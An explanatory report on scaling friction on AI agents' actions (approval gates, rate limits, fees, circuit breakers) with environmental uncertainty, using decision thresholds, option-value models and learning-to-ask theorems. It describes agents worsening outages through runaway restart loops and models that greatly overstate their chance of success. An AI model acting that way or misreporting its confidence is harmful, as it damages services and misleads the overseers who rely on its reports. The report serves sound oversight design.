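# Should AI agents face more friction when their environment becomes uncertain?

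## What friction on an agent's actions is, and what it could depend on

An AI agent is a software system, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions in the world as well as answering questions. Agents fetch web pages, run commands on computers, trade, and drive cars. They work in a loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides into gathering context, taking an action, and observing the outcome. What an agent can do depends on the tools and permissions its operators give it. When an agent takes a wrong action, it has already changed something by the time anyone looks, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer usually does no damage until somebody acts on it.

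Agents now do much of their work with little supervision, and their designers have to decide how freely to let them act. One proposal is to add friction when an agent's environment becomes volatile or unfamiliar, by slowing its actions, penalizing them or requiring approval for them, and to reduce the friction when conditions settle.

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers finds that one has slowed down because its memory is nearly full. It restarts the server, customers lose perhaps a minute of service, and memory use returns to normal. Microsoft's *Run modes*, a documentation page for a commercial agent of this kind, uses almost the same example. Now suppose that dozens of servers slow down together because a database they all rely on has failed. Each server shows much the same symptom as before, but restarting it no longer fixes the problem and takes a machine offline that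 was still serving some customers. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a design for securing such agents, describes a loop in which the agent worsens an incident by repeatedly restarting a program whose failures come from a database it depends on. Podala Narasimha considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice, because they need no attacker.

### Four forms of friction

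Friction is anything that makes an action slower, more expensive or conditional on approval without forbidding it outright. Designers of decision-support software already use the word for constraints on people. In *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, La Rosa and Beretta use it to mean deliberate constraints that slow or challenge a person's interactions with an AI system, such as a wait of several seconds before its advice appears. In this report, friction applies to the agent's actions and takes four forms: approval, delay, price and halt.

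When an action requires approval, the agent proposes it and waits for a human reviewer to allow or reject it. Passing a decision to someone else before acting is called escalation. In Podala Narasimha's design, a gateway between the agent and its tools holds back the restart and shows an engineer the exact command, a preview of its effect, the agent's reasons and who requested it. The engineer's approval covers only that command and expires. An automated check, a second model or program that allows or blocks actions, can replace the reviewer. Approval is required only for the actions that somebody thought to include. Microsoft's agent shows Approve and Deny buttons for operations on cloud infrastructure, but it sends emails and posts messages without them unless the customer adds further controls.

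A delay makes the agent wait before it acts, and a rate limit caps how many actions it can take in a given period, such as three restarts an hour. Neither needs a reviewer. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for handing tasks to agents, proposes cooldown periods so that a task is not passed back and forth between barely qualified agents.

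They also propose fees that rise when an agent reassigns work too often. For the server agent, a fee could be points deducted from an hourly allowance, with a restart using one point on a quiet day and five during an outage. The agent can still restart whatever it likes until the points run out. A fee does little, however, unless the agent is designed to economise.

A halt stops all activity for a time. A circuit breaker triggers a halt automatically when a measured limit is crossed. Podala Narasimha's breaker trips after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated refusals by the policy software, or when a change has not improved the signal that prompted it. It then hands the incident to a person. Another proposal would have breakers trip in tiers across a whole population of agents. People can also call a halt themselves. *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues'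 account of how Google uses AI to keep its services running, describes a "Red Button" that lets engineers pause all agent actions under way, block new ones, or withdraw the agents' permission to act alone.

A halt is close to a ban, except that it is temporary. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* describes a real ban, under which the server agent cannot delete anything in any mode, and a person who wants to delete something has to use a separate tool. That may be sensible, but it is not friction, because it does not loosen when conditions improve.

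### Autonomy as a setting

Designers can add or remove friction because what an agent is able to do is separate from what it is allowed to do alone. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes this argument, treating autonomy as a design decision about how far an agent acts without its user. It sorts agents into five levels by the role the user keeps.

At the lowest level, the user is an operator. With the server agent, an engineer runs the maintenance and asks the agent for a log summary or a suggested command. As a collaborator, the engineer divides the work with the agent and can take over its share at any time. As a consultant, the engineer gives direction and feedback while the agent does the planning and the work. As an approver, the engineer hears from the agent only when it is stuck or when an action is consequential enough to need approval. As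 an observer, the engineer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The same model, with the same tools and surroundings, can operate at any of the five levels. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each step, and a weak one can run unattended on a narrow task. The essay also proposes that an outside body issue certificates capping an agent's autonomy in a given environment, to be renewed whenever that environment changes. Scaled friction would adjust autonomy much faster, so the engineer might go from observer to approver within fifteen minutes without any change to the model.

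### What could set the amount

The simplest rule sets friction by the type of action. Podala Narasimha's version sorts actions into four types, then by which copy of the system the agent is working on. Software companies commonly keep separate copies for development, rehearsal (staging), and live use by customers (production).

| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
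| Read logs and measurements | automatic | automatic | automatic |
| Propose a change | automatic | automatic | automatic, but a person reviews and merges it |
| Change something directly | automatic | notify a person | approval |
| Delete | approval | approval | denied |

Engineers call these copies "environments", which can be confusing because nothing in the table changes when production is in trouble. A restart needs the same approval during an outage as it does during normal operation. Microsoft's agent works similarly. Customers choose between approval and autonomous action for each response plan or scheduled task, and the documentation recommends approval for production incidents and autonomy for rehearsal systems and daily health checks.

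Friction can instead depend on the stakes of an action and on whether anyone can undo it. Singapore's IMDA, the government agency for digital media and communications, wants organisations to define checkpoints for human approval, such as at high-stakes or irreversible actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The software sorts actions by reversibility and by how much damage a mistake would do. Tomašev and colleagues class making a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email as irreversible, and drafting an email as reversible. They are right to list criticality, uncertainty and reversibility as separate traits of a task, since a routine payment can be irreversible without being uncertain.

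Finally, friction could depend on the state of the environment when the agent acts. Only this option makes scaled friction possible, where the amount of friction rises and falls with a measure of environmental uncertainty. Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google observe that "draining" a group of machines, which means sending its traffic elsewhere, may be low-risk under normal conditions but high-risk during a regional peak, presumably because the other machines have little spare capacity. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas (2026), in *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages*, add that returning to an earlier version of a program is generally safe, but not while the service is receiving new settings. They also give a sample policy, "No global restarts during peak traffic". That policy depends on the state of the environment but barely on uncertainty, because everyone can predict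 what a global restart would do at peak hours.

Google's system also contains something closer to scaled friction. When an agent asks to carry out a repair on its own, a separate control program assesses the request. If the program detects an elevated risk score or an anomalous state of production, it downgrades the request and sends it to an engineer for approval. There are only two levels of friction, no approval or an engineer's approval, but the level for the same repair can change with conditions in production.

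### Volatile, unfamiliar, unclear

Environmental uncertainty is how hard the state of the surroundings makes it to predict an action's consequences. It can come from volatility, which is fast or large change in a known kind of environment. It can also come from unfamiliarity, which is when a situation is unlike those in which developers trained or tested the agent, whether or not anything in it is changing.

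The neuroscience paper *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty* (Marshall, Mathys and colleagues, 2016) illustrates three kinds of uncertainty with a London commuter predicting her journey time. If she has just moved to a new part of town, she does not know the route, and each trip makes her less uncertain. If the Olympics bring in crowds for an unknown period, even a route she knows well no longer takes the time she expects. Some of her uncertainty also comes from chance events, such as an unplanned station closure, and she cannot remove it by learning.

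For the server agent, traffic that triples within ten minutes is volatile, even if the agent has handled fifty such surges. A database the company installed last week may run steadily and still be unfamiliar. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) gives a similar medical example. A hospital buys a new ultrasound device whose readings run higher on average, and an agent that learned from the old readings starts to report healthy patients as abnormal. An alarm triggered only by volatility could easily miss this change.

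A surge and an unfamiliar database probably call for different kinds of friction. A delay makes sense in a surge, because the surge may pass. Waiting doesn't help with a database the agent has never used, so the agent needs an answer from somebody who knows it. An outage can involve both a surge and an unfamiliar system.

An unclear instruction can make an agent uncertain even when its environment is stable. The server agent may hesitate when told to "clean up the old machines" because nobody has said which machines count as old. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) uses the request "find me a shirt", with no colour or size. An agent that reports low confidence should proceed with care if the reason is that it faces many similar shirts, but ask the user if the request leaves out what they want. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin,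 Lan and colleagues, 2026) similarly matches the remedy to the source of the uncertainty, with a question to the user for an ambiguous request, a search or a handover for missing knowledge, and repeated queries or outside checks for an unreliable tool or environment. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish these sources, so a system that turned every low score into a delay would slow the agent down in cases where one question to the user would have settled the matter.

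### Why add friction in a crisis, and why not

Supporters of scaled friction can argue that errors are more likely and spread further when conditions are bad. Measurements go out of date within minutes, and lessons from ordinary days stop applying, such as when a restart no longer fixes the problem. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that systems built to react to anomalies can amplify them and trigger cascading failures, and that an AI agent's mistakes can spread faster and more widely than a human operator's. Reviewers who see approval requests all day also learn to approve them by reflex, so it makes sense to save the requests for when review is needed. Tomašev and colleagues similarly suggest that fixed checks suit stable environments, while highly uncertain ones require people to intervene as needed.

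But delay also does the most harm during those hours. Google's engineers count "Bad Customer Minutes", and according to Carlesso and Medrano Llamas they typically have a target of five minutes just to acknowledge an alert. Waiting another five minutes for an approval is a small nuisance on a quiet day, but during an outage it prolongs the disruption for every affected customer. La Rosa and Beretta, who favour friction, accept that some kinds can be counterproductive when time is critical.

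Reviewers are also busiest then. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe on-call engineers overwhelmed by alerts, monitoring data and log entries during an incident, and approval requests would go to the same people. When one disturbance affects many agents, they may all ask for help at once, as driverless cars did during a blackout in San Francisco.

These objections apply more to some forms of friction than to others. The shortage of reviewers is a strong objection to requiring approval, but hardly matters for a rate limit. The harm from delay depends on whether the action would have worked. In the database failure, holding back a restart does almost no harm, because the restart was useless. In an outage where the agent has found the right repair, each minute of waiting causes avoidable damage. Nobody can be sure at the time which kind of outage it is, so the case for delay depends heavily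 on the empirical question of how often the agent is right under bad conditions.

Friction can also fail overall because of relocated harm, which is harm that disappears where friction is added and reappears elsewhere. Suppose the company requires approval for every restart during an outage. The agent's wrong restarts fall to zero, so its error log improves. But the engineer on duty, who now answers a request every minute, overlooks the alert about the failed database, and the site stays down for an extra hour.

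## How uncertainty should change the threshold for acting alone

An agent that can ask for approval needs a rule for when to ask. The simplest rule compares the cost of a question with the cost of a mistake. Suppose a question costs c, mostly in a reviewer's time, a wrong action costs w, and the agent has a probability p of being right. Asking costs c regardless of the answer. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and w if it is wrong, which comes to (1 − p)w on average. So the agent should act when (1 − p)w is no greater than c, or in other words when

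p ≥ 1 − c/w

An agent should act without asking when its probability of being right is above a threshold, which equals 1 − (time lost by asking / time lost by a wrong action). If a question takes five minutes of an engineer's time and a wrong restart loses the equivalent of twenty, the threshold is 1 − 5/20, or 75%. An agent that is 80% sure should restart the server, because it expects to lose four minutes by acting and five by asking. At 70%, it should ask, because it expects to lose six minutes by acting.

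DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that no other threshold does as well if the agent is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. They also assume that both costs are known and fixed, and they define the right answer as whatever the human would have chosen, so the reviewer is never wrong in their model.

The rule goes back at least to 1970, when the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition program should refuse to classify something. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) restates Chow's rule for yes-or-no questions. If the penalty is 0.2 for refusing and 1 for an error, the program should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answer no when it is below 20%, and refuse in between. The program answers yes whether the probability is 88% or 96%, so an agent's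 confidence has to be accurate mainly near the threshold.

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz applied the same reasoning to software that acts for a user. His example, Microsoft's LookOut, read an incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. With three options there are two thresholds. Suppose that opening the calendar scores 1 if the user wants it and 0 if not, that doing nothing scores 0 if the user wants it and 1 if not, and that asking scores 0.8 if the user wants it and 0.7 if not. The program should then do nothing if the probability that the user wants the calendar is below about 27%, ask if it is between 27% and 78%, and open the calendar if it is above 78%.

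Horvitz also noticed that the thresholds can rise or fall with the situation. When the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted calendar is more annoying, so the program should be surer before it opens one. When the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the program should act on less confidence. An outage pushes the threshold in both directions, because mistakes and inaction both do more harm.

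Recent designs often replace the fixed threshold with an estimate of how much the user's answer would help. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) objects that confidence thresholds are brittle, need tuning for every task and can ignore the stakes. Its agent asks a question when the expected improvement from the answer exceeds the effort demanded of the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) introduces REVOIR, an assistant that makes a similar comparison. On a test of how well assistants satisfy users' preferences, REVOIR succeeded 56 to 59% of the time, against 44% for an assistant trained specifically for the task, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored around six points higher than an assistant that always asked. Extra questions therefore do not reliably improve results, even without counting the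 user's time.

### Bad conditions already produce more questions

An agent doesn't necessarily need a higher threshold when its environment becomes uncertain, because uncertainty affects p first. If the agent's estimates of p are reasonably good, they fall when conditions get worse, and more of its decisions fall below the existing threshold.

Suppose the server agent makes a hundred decisions on an ordinary day. It is 95% sure of ninety of them and 60% sure of the other ten. If it asks whenever it is less than 75% sure, it asks ten questions. During an outage, it is 95% sure of only forty decisions and 60% sure of the other sixty, so under the same threshold it asks sixty questions, and friction rises sixfold.

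Now suppose the company also raises the threshold to 97% during outages, to be safe. The agent then asks about the other forty decisions too. At five minutes each, those questions take 200 minutes of engineers' time, but they prevent two mistakes on average, which saves only forty. The company has counted the same uncertainty twice, once in the agent's confidence and again in the threshold, and this wastes its engineers' time when they have the least to spare.

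### When the threshold itself should rise

A higher threshold makes sense when mistakes become more harmful relative to the burden of asking. If a wrong restart loses fifty minutes during peak traffic instead of twenty, the threshold rises from 75% to 90%. If the engineer's time also becomes two and a half times as valuable, the threshold returns to 75%, because only the ratio of harm to burden matters. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that acts whenever its uncertainty score is below a limit. When handing over a decision was about as bad as an error or worse, the best limit was 1.0, which let the robot act every time. When an error was twenty times as bad as a handover, the best limit was 0.236, and the robot handed over many of its decisions.

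The threshold may also need to change when p becomes less trustworthy. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's analysis, an agent that consistently overstates its chances has a lower effective threshold than the company set, and the extra cost grows with the size of the bias. If the threshold is 75% and the agent reports 75% when its real chance is 60%, the effective threshold is 60%. A company that knows its agent is 15 points too confident during outages can correct for this by raising the threshold to 90%. An underconfident agent calls for a lower threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found biases in both directions when they measured language models, so the company has to measure its own agent.

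Random error is harder to correct than bias. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer the best one when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of case. These thresholds need not all go up. Suppose that in an outage, the agent's stated confidence and its past success rate in similar outages deserve equal weight. If the agent reports 85% but has been right 55% of the time, the combined estimate is 70% and it should ask. If it reports 65% but has been right 90% of the time, the combined estimate is 77.5% and it should act, even though its stated confidence is below the threshold.

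In the extreme case, an agent's stated confidence carries no information, and the decision to act alone has to rest entirely on its track record. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, recommend this approach for today's robots. They measure how often a model correctly diagnoses each type of failure, and their reference policy always asks about the types on which the model's accuracy is below the threshold. They stress that p describes the agent and not the world, so an agent that usually misdiagnoses a problem should ask even if a good diagnostician would find it easy.

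If a mistake at any step could bring down the service, the p that the company compares with the threshold should be the probability that the agent gets every step right. An agent that is 95% sure of each of ten steps clears a 75% threshold every time, but if its errors are independent, it has only a 60% chance of finishing without one. In practice, the errors are not independent, because each step builds on the agent's earlier outputs. Lin and colleagues show that, as a result, confidence that is well calibrated for single steps may not be calibrated for the whole task.

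The remaining reason to raise the threshold is that an agent considering an irreversible action might learn more about it by waiting. This requires a separate calculation, which follows the case of a slow or mistaken reviewer.

### Slow and mistaken reviewers

The basic rule assumes that a reviewer answers at once and is always right. Even *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, which tunes the threshold to penalties, assumes a fixed penalty for handing over a decision and leaves out failures by whoever takes over. These assumptions are least likely to hold in a crisis.

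Let d be the cost of the delay while the agent waits for an answer, and let e be the probability that the reviewer gives the wrong one. Asking now costs c + d for certain, plus ew on average for the reviewer's mistakes. Acting still costs (1 − p)w on average. The agent should act when

p ≥ 1 − e − (c + d)/w

This extension was derived for this report and is not a published result, though Pathak and Krishna's formula for robots reduces to it in a special case. The table gives some thresholds for c = 5.

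| Situation | d | w | e | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate and correct answers | 0 | 100 | 0 | 95% |
| Slow answers | 40 | 100 | 0 | 55% |
| Slow answers, one in ten wrong | 40 | 100 | 0.1 | 45% |
| Slow answers, mistakes three times as costly | 40 | 300 | 0 | 85% |
| Slow answers, one in ten wrong, mistakes three times as costly | 40 | 300 | 0.1 | 75% |

Delay alone lowers the threshold from 95% to 55%, so the same crisis that makes an agent less sure of itself can also be a reason for it to ask less often. The company is still worse off at the lower threshold, where asking and acting both have an average loss of 45, up from 5 at the 95% threshold. Using the formula only gets the company the less bad option, and it would gain far more from getting answers faster than from tuning the threshold.

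An outage usually raises w as well as d, since a mistake keeps the service down for longer and does more harm before anyone notices it. If both double from the second row of the table, to d = 80 and w = 200, the threshold is 57.5%, almost the same as before. Which way the threshold should move depends on how much more harmful mistakes and delays have each become, so knowing that there is an outage isn't enough to tell.

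The size of d depends on how busy the reviewers are. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who has a fixed probability of being free in each period, so the expected wait is one divided by that probability. If an engineer has an even chance of being free in each minute, the agent waits two minutes on average. If the chance falls to one in twenty, the average wait is twenty minutes. If each minute of waiting adds 2 to d, then d rises from 4 to 40, and the threshold for the same action falls from 91% to 55%.

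Pathak and Krishna calculate how confident a simulated robot arm should be in its diagnosis to act alone after failing to pick something up. A correct repair carries a penalty of 1, a wrong repair adds 10 more, and a question carries a penalty of 3. A scripted stand-in for the human names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. The robot should act alone if its diagnosis has at least a 59% chance of being right. If the human always named the true cause, this threshold would be 70%. Changing the penalty for a question has an even larger effect. The threshold is 82% at a penalty of 1 and 24% at a penalty of 6, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

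The e in the formula has to be the reviewer's error rate on the decisions the agent refers to them, which are likely to be harder than average. If an unfamiliar database confuses the agent, it may confuse the engineer too. In that case p falls and e rises, and asking may not help at all. A later section covers the evidence on how often reviewers are wrong in practice.

Besides acting or asking, an agent can gather more information or do only part of the task. In Pathak and Krishna's benchmark, a classifier that read the robot's force sensors identified the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time, while classifiers that used the camera levelled off at about 55%. A robot that can read its own wrist sensors should do so before interrupting anyone. The server agent could likewise check whether the database is responding before it restarts a server or calls an engineer. Horvitz suggests doing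 less but doing it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* models an agent that can search for an answer itself and can also ask a human. Asking incurs one fee when the agent submits the question, another when the human replies, and delay costs in between. The best policy is to search until a certain number of attempts have failed, then ask, and keep searching while the human is unavailable as long as another search is worth its cost. In one example, the agent asks immediately if the submission fee is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the fee is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Raising the fee twentyfold, from 3 to 60, therefore adds only five failed searches before the agent asks. An agent that keeps failing will eventually ask, so at least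 in this example, a high fee mostly delays questions.

### What waiting is worth

Delay, treated so far only as a drawback, can also be useful if the agent learns something while it waits and the action can't be undone.

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop land when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. Because development cannot be undone, preserving the land now lets a planner learn more before choosing. This gives preservation an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out, even for a planner who does not mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and named it the irreversibility effect. The OECD stresses in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that this value exists only when uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity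 to learn are all present.

Suppose an agent is considering an action that is worth 10 if it is right and −40 if it is wrong, and the agent has an 85% chance of being right. Acting now has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40 = 2.5, so it is better than not acting at all. But suppose the agent can first wait to learn whether the action is right, and waiting reduces the payoff by 1 in either case. The agent then acts only if the action is right, which gives an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 1 = 7.5, three times that of acting now.

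If the agent can undo a mistake at a loss of 1, acting now is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 1 = 8.35, which is more than waiting is worth. The agent's confidence and the loss from waiting are the same in both cases, and only the loss from reversing the mistake has changed.

The basic threshold also applies when the agent can wait instead of asking. Suppose waiting does 1 unit of harm and reveals the truth, as asking a reviewer who is never wrong would. If a mistake does 40 units of harm, the agent should act now only if it is at least 97.5% (1 − 1/40) confident that the action is right. If a mistake does 1 unit of harm, the threshold is zero and the agent should go ahead.

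Most waits reveal only part of what the agent needs to know. In the example, mistakes cause an average loss of 6, so a wait that causes a loss of 1 is worthwhile only if it would expose more than a sixth of them. A company that imposes a two-minute delay on every restart should therefore know what the agent is supposed to learn during that time. The agent could check whether other servers slow down too, which would point to the database.

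The argument can also favour acting sooner, since inaction is sometimes irreversible. If a disk is about to fill up and the database will then lose customers' orders, waiting for more information means losing those orders permanently. Environmental economists face the same problem with pollution that builds up over time. Installing a power plant's filters too early wastes money that can't be recovered, but waiting too long leaves permanent pollution.

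Two common measures of the value of waiting are easy to confuse. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that environmental economists measure the value of learning, given that one waits, while the measure used in finance is the net value of waiting when learning is possible. In the example of the irreversible action, waiting is worth 7.5 with learning and 1.5 without it, so the learning is worth 6. Acting now is worth 2.5, so the net value of waiting is 5. The two measures differ by 1, which is the value lost by delaying.

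The finance version comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), which Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, relates to the earlier work on preservation. Their basic model has an investor who can pay a fixed cost, which nobody will refund, for a project whose value moves up and down at random. The opportunity never expires. Investing as soon as the value exceeds the cost is a mistake, because the investor gives up the chance to see whether the value falls. The investor should wait until the value is at least β/(β − 1) times the cost, where

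β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √( [(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ² )

Here r is the interest rate, σ is the volatility of the project's value, and δ is the payout rate, the income the investor gives up by waiting, as a share of the project's value. The results below use 4% a year for both r and δ.

| Volatility (σ) | β | Value needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.0 |
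| 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 |

This is the strongest theoretical support for making friction depend on volatility, because volatility appears directly in the formula, not only through its effect on p or w. When values swing widely, waiting lets the investor avoid the large losses and keep the large gains.

But the result depends heavily on the payout rate, δ. At 40% volatility, raising δ from 4% to 40% reduces the multiple from 3.7 to 1.2. An outage looks more like the high-payout case, because a repair loses much of its value with every minute of delay. The model also assumes that the opportunity lasts forever, but a chance to stop a failure from spreading may last only a few minutes. The formula therefore suits an agent deciding whether to sign a long contract in a turbulent market better than one deciding whether to restart a server. Its numbers should not be applied directly to agents, but the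 direction of the effect should hold for actions that are irreversible and can wait.

### Mistakes that nobody can repair

As w grows, the threshold 1 − c/w approaches 100%, so an agent that could cause irreparable harm should almost never act alone. But an agent that always asks saves nobody any work. Several theorems address whether such an agent could safely learn to ask less often.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that faces a long series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities. This makes the problem much harder than ordinary learning, where a low average error rate is good enough. An agent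 that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps.

The agent never sees these probabilities, just as people in the real world find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor, by assuming that an action the mentor took in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Formally, the loss in safety from reusing the mentor's action is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

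The first result is that if the share of decisions the agent asks about shrinks toward zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the number of decisions grows. Regret here is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's, so a regret near 1 means that the mentor is almost certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause it. In general, then, an agent can rule out this outcome only if it keeps asking about a share of its decisions that doesn't shrink toward zero.

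The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent find the right action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent makes a million decisions but asks only 1,000 questions. It never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, and in those it can only guess. With L equal to 1, each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only about 1 in 40,000, but the agent guesses wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then around 1 in 80,000, compared with 100% for the mentor.

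Plaut and colleagues prove their positive result for a mentor whose policy belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn in a setting where no mistake is fatal. (The technical condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated on particular cases. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns the class can fit.) In that case, there is an agent whose regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero as the number of decisions grows.

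The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy, asks the mentor at random moments, and shifts weight towards the policies that match the answers, which keeps its mistakes rare. Before acting, it also asks the mentor unless the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar enough situation. This second rule adds friction when the situation is unfamiliar, and it keeps each mistake small because the agent only acts alone near a case it has asked about.

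*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that have to achieve something as well as stay safe. In the earlier model, the agent could do well just by avoiding disaster. In the new one, it also collects rewards, and its actions change which situations it meets next, sometimes permanently. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If they had instead compared it with the best possible result from wherever the agent ended up, a car that had crashed could still score perfectly, because the crash itself wouldn't count against it. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall per decision, relative to the mentor, approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help.

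These guarantees apply to the long run, which can be very long. In the 2025 paper, the bound on the number of questions grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million decisions is about 32,000 questions when n is 1 and more than 500,000 when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is slight when n is large and that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting the agent with recorded examples could help considerably.

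Several of their assumptions are also likely to fail in a crisis. They assume that the mentor always answers before the agent acts, so asking causes no delay. They also assume that the agent sees everything relevant about its situation and can measure perfectly how similar two situations are. This amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliarity, and Plaut and colleagues note that building one remains a major open problem. If the server agent's description of its situation leaves out the failed database, for example, the agent will judge the outage to be similar to an ordinary day and restart the server without asking. The mentor's policy also has to stay fixed so that old answers remain good. Finally, the guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless engineer will be about as safe as that engineer.

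Cohen and Hutter reached a related result earlier with a different method, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent keeps a large set of possible models of the world and updates the probability of each as it gathers evidence. It selects the most probable models until they cover a fixed share of the total probability, such as 95%, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across them. Raising the share makes the agent more pessimistic. The agent hands a decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than its own cautious plan, or when every plan looks worthless in the worst case.

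Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause any event in a broad class, even if its designers could not have described the event in advance. For any event that has never happened, the agent's set of models includes one that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can rule this model out until the event happens. As long as the agent considers the model plausible enough to plan around, it will judge any plan that causes the event to be worthless.

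This agent needs no measure of similarity between situations, and its models can describe a world that keeps changing, which is closer to the conditions that scaled friction is meant for. However, one of its models has to be true, and the guarantees put no limit on how long the agent will take to match its mentor. The calculations are also intractable except with very simple sets of models. Plaut and colleagues used distances between situations partly to avoid this intractability, so their guarantee depends on a reliable detector of unfamiliar situations.

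## How to detect that conditions have become volatile or unfamiliar

Scaled friction needs a number that rises when conditions get worse. Designers can get it from the agent, such as by asking how sure it is, or from the surroundings, such as by counting failed requests. The number has to differ between decisions that need friction and those that don't, and calibration alone does not ensure this. An agent that succeeds at 65% of its tasks and reports 65% confidence in each one is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its good decisions from its bad ones. Similarly, when Lin and colleagues corrected the forecasts of a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, the calibration error fell to zero because the corrected forecast was 11% almost every time.

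Researchers therefore also measure how often a signal is more favourable for a randomly chosen successful run than for a randomly chosen failed one. This ranking accuracy, called AUROC, is 100% for a perfect signal and 50% for a coin toss.

### Stated confidence

The easiest signal to collect is the agent's own estimate of its chance of success, which it can write down as a percentage before each action. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 software repair tasks, using three models that were among the strongest at the time. One copy of a model tried to write the repair. Other copies, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success before the attempt, at several points during it, and afterward.

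| Model | Actual success | Before starting | A quarter of the way | Three quarters of the way | After finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Almost all the estimates were too high. A company can correct for a steady bias, but these estimates also barely separated good repairs from bad ones. Ranking accuracy after finishing was between 51% and 58%. Confidence fell during the work about equally in the runs that succeeded and the runs that failed, so a trigger based on that drop would have added friction late in most runs, whether or not anything was wrong.

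Estimates made before the work began ranked slightly better, at 53% to 64%, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible-looking repair makes the model more confident. In one case, the model's estimate was 45% beforehand because it might get the exact name of a browser setting wrong. The estimate rose to 82% after the model saw the finished repair, but the repair failed.

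Telling the models to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, lowered their estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by the same amount for good and bad repairs, so subtracting a constant would have had the same effect. The other two models lowered theirs more for bad repairs, as a trigger requires, but the differences were not statistically significant.

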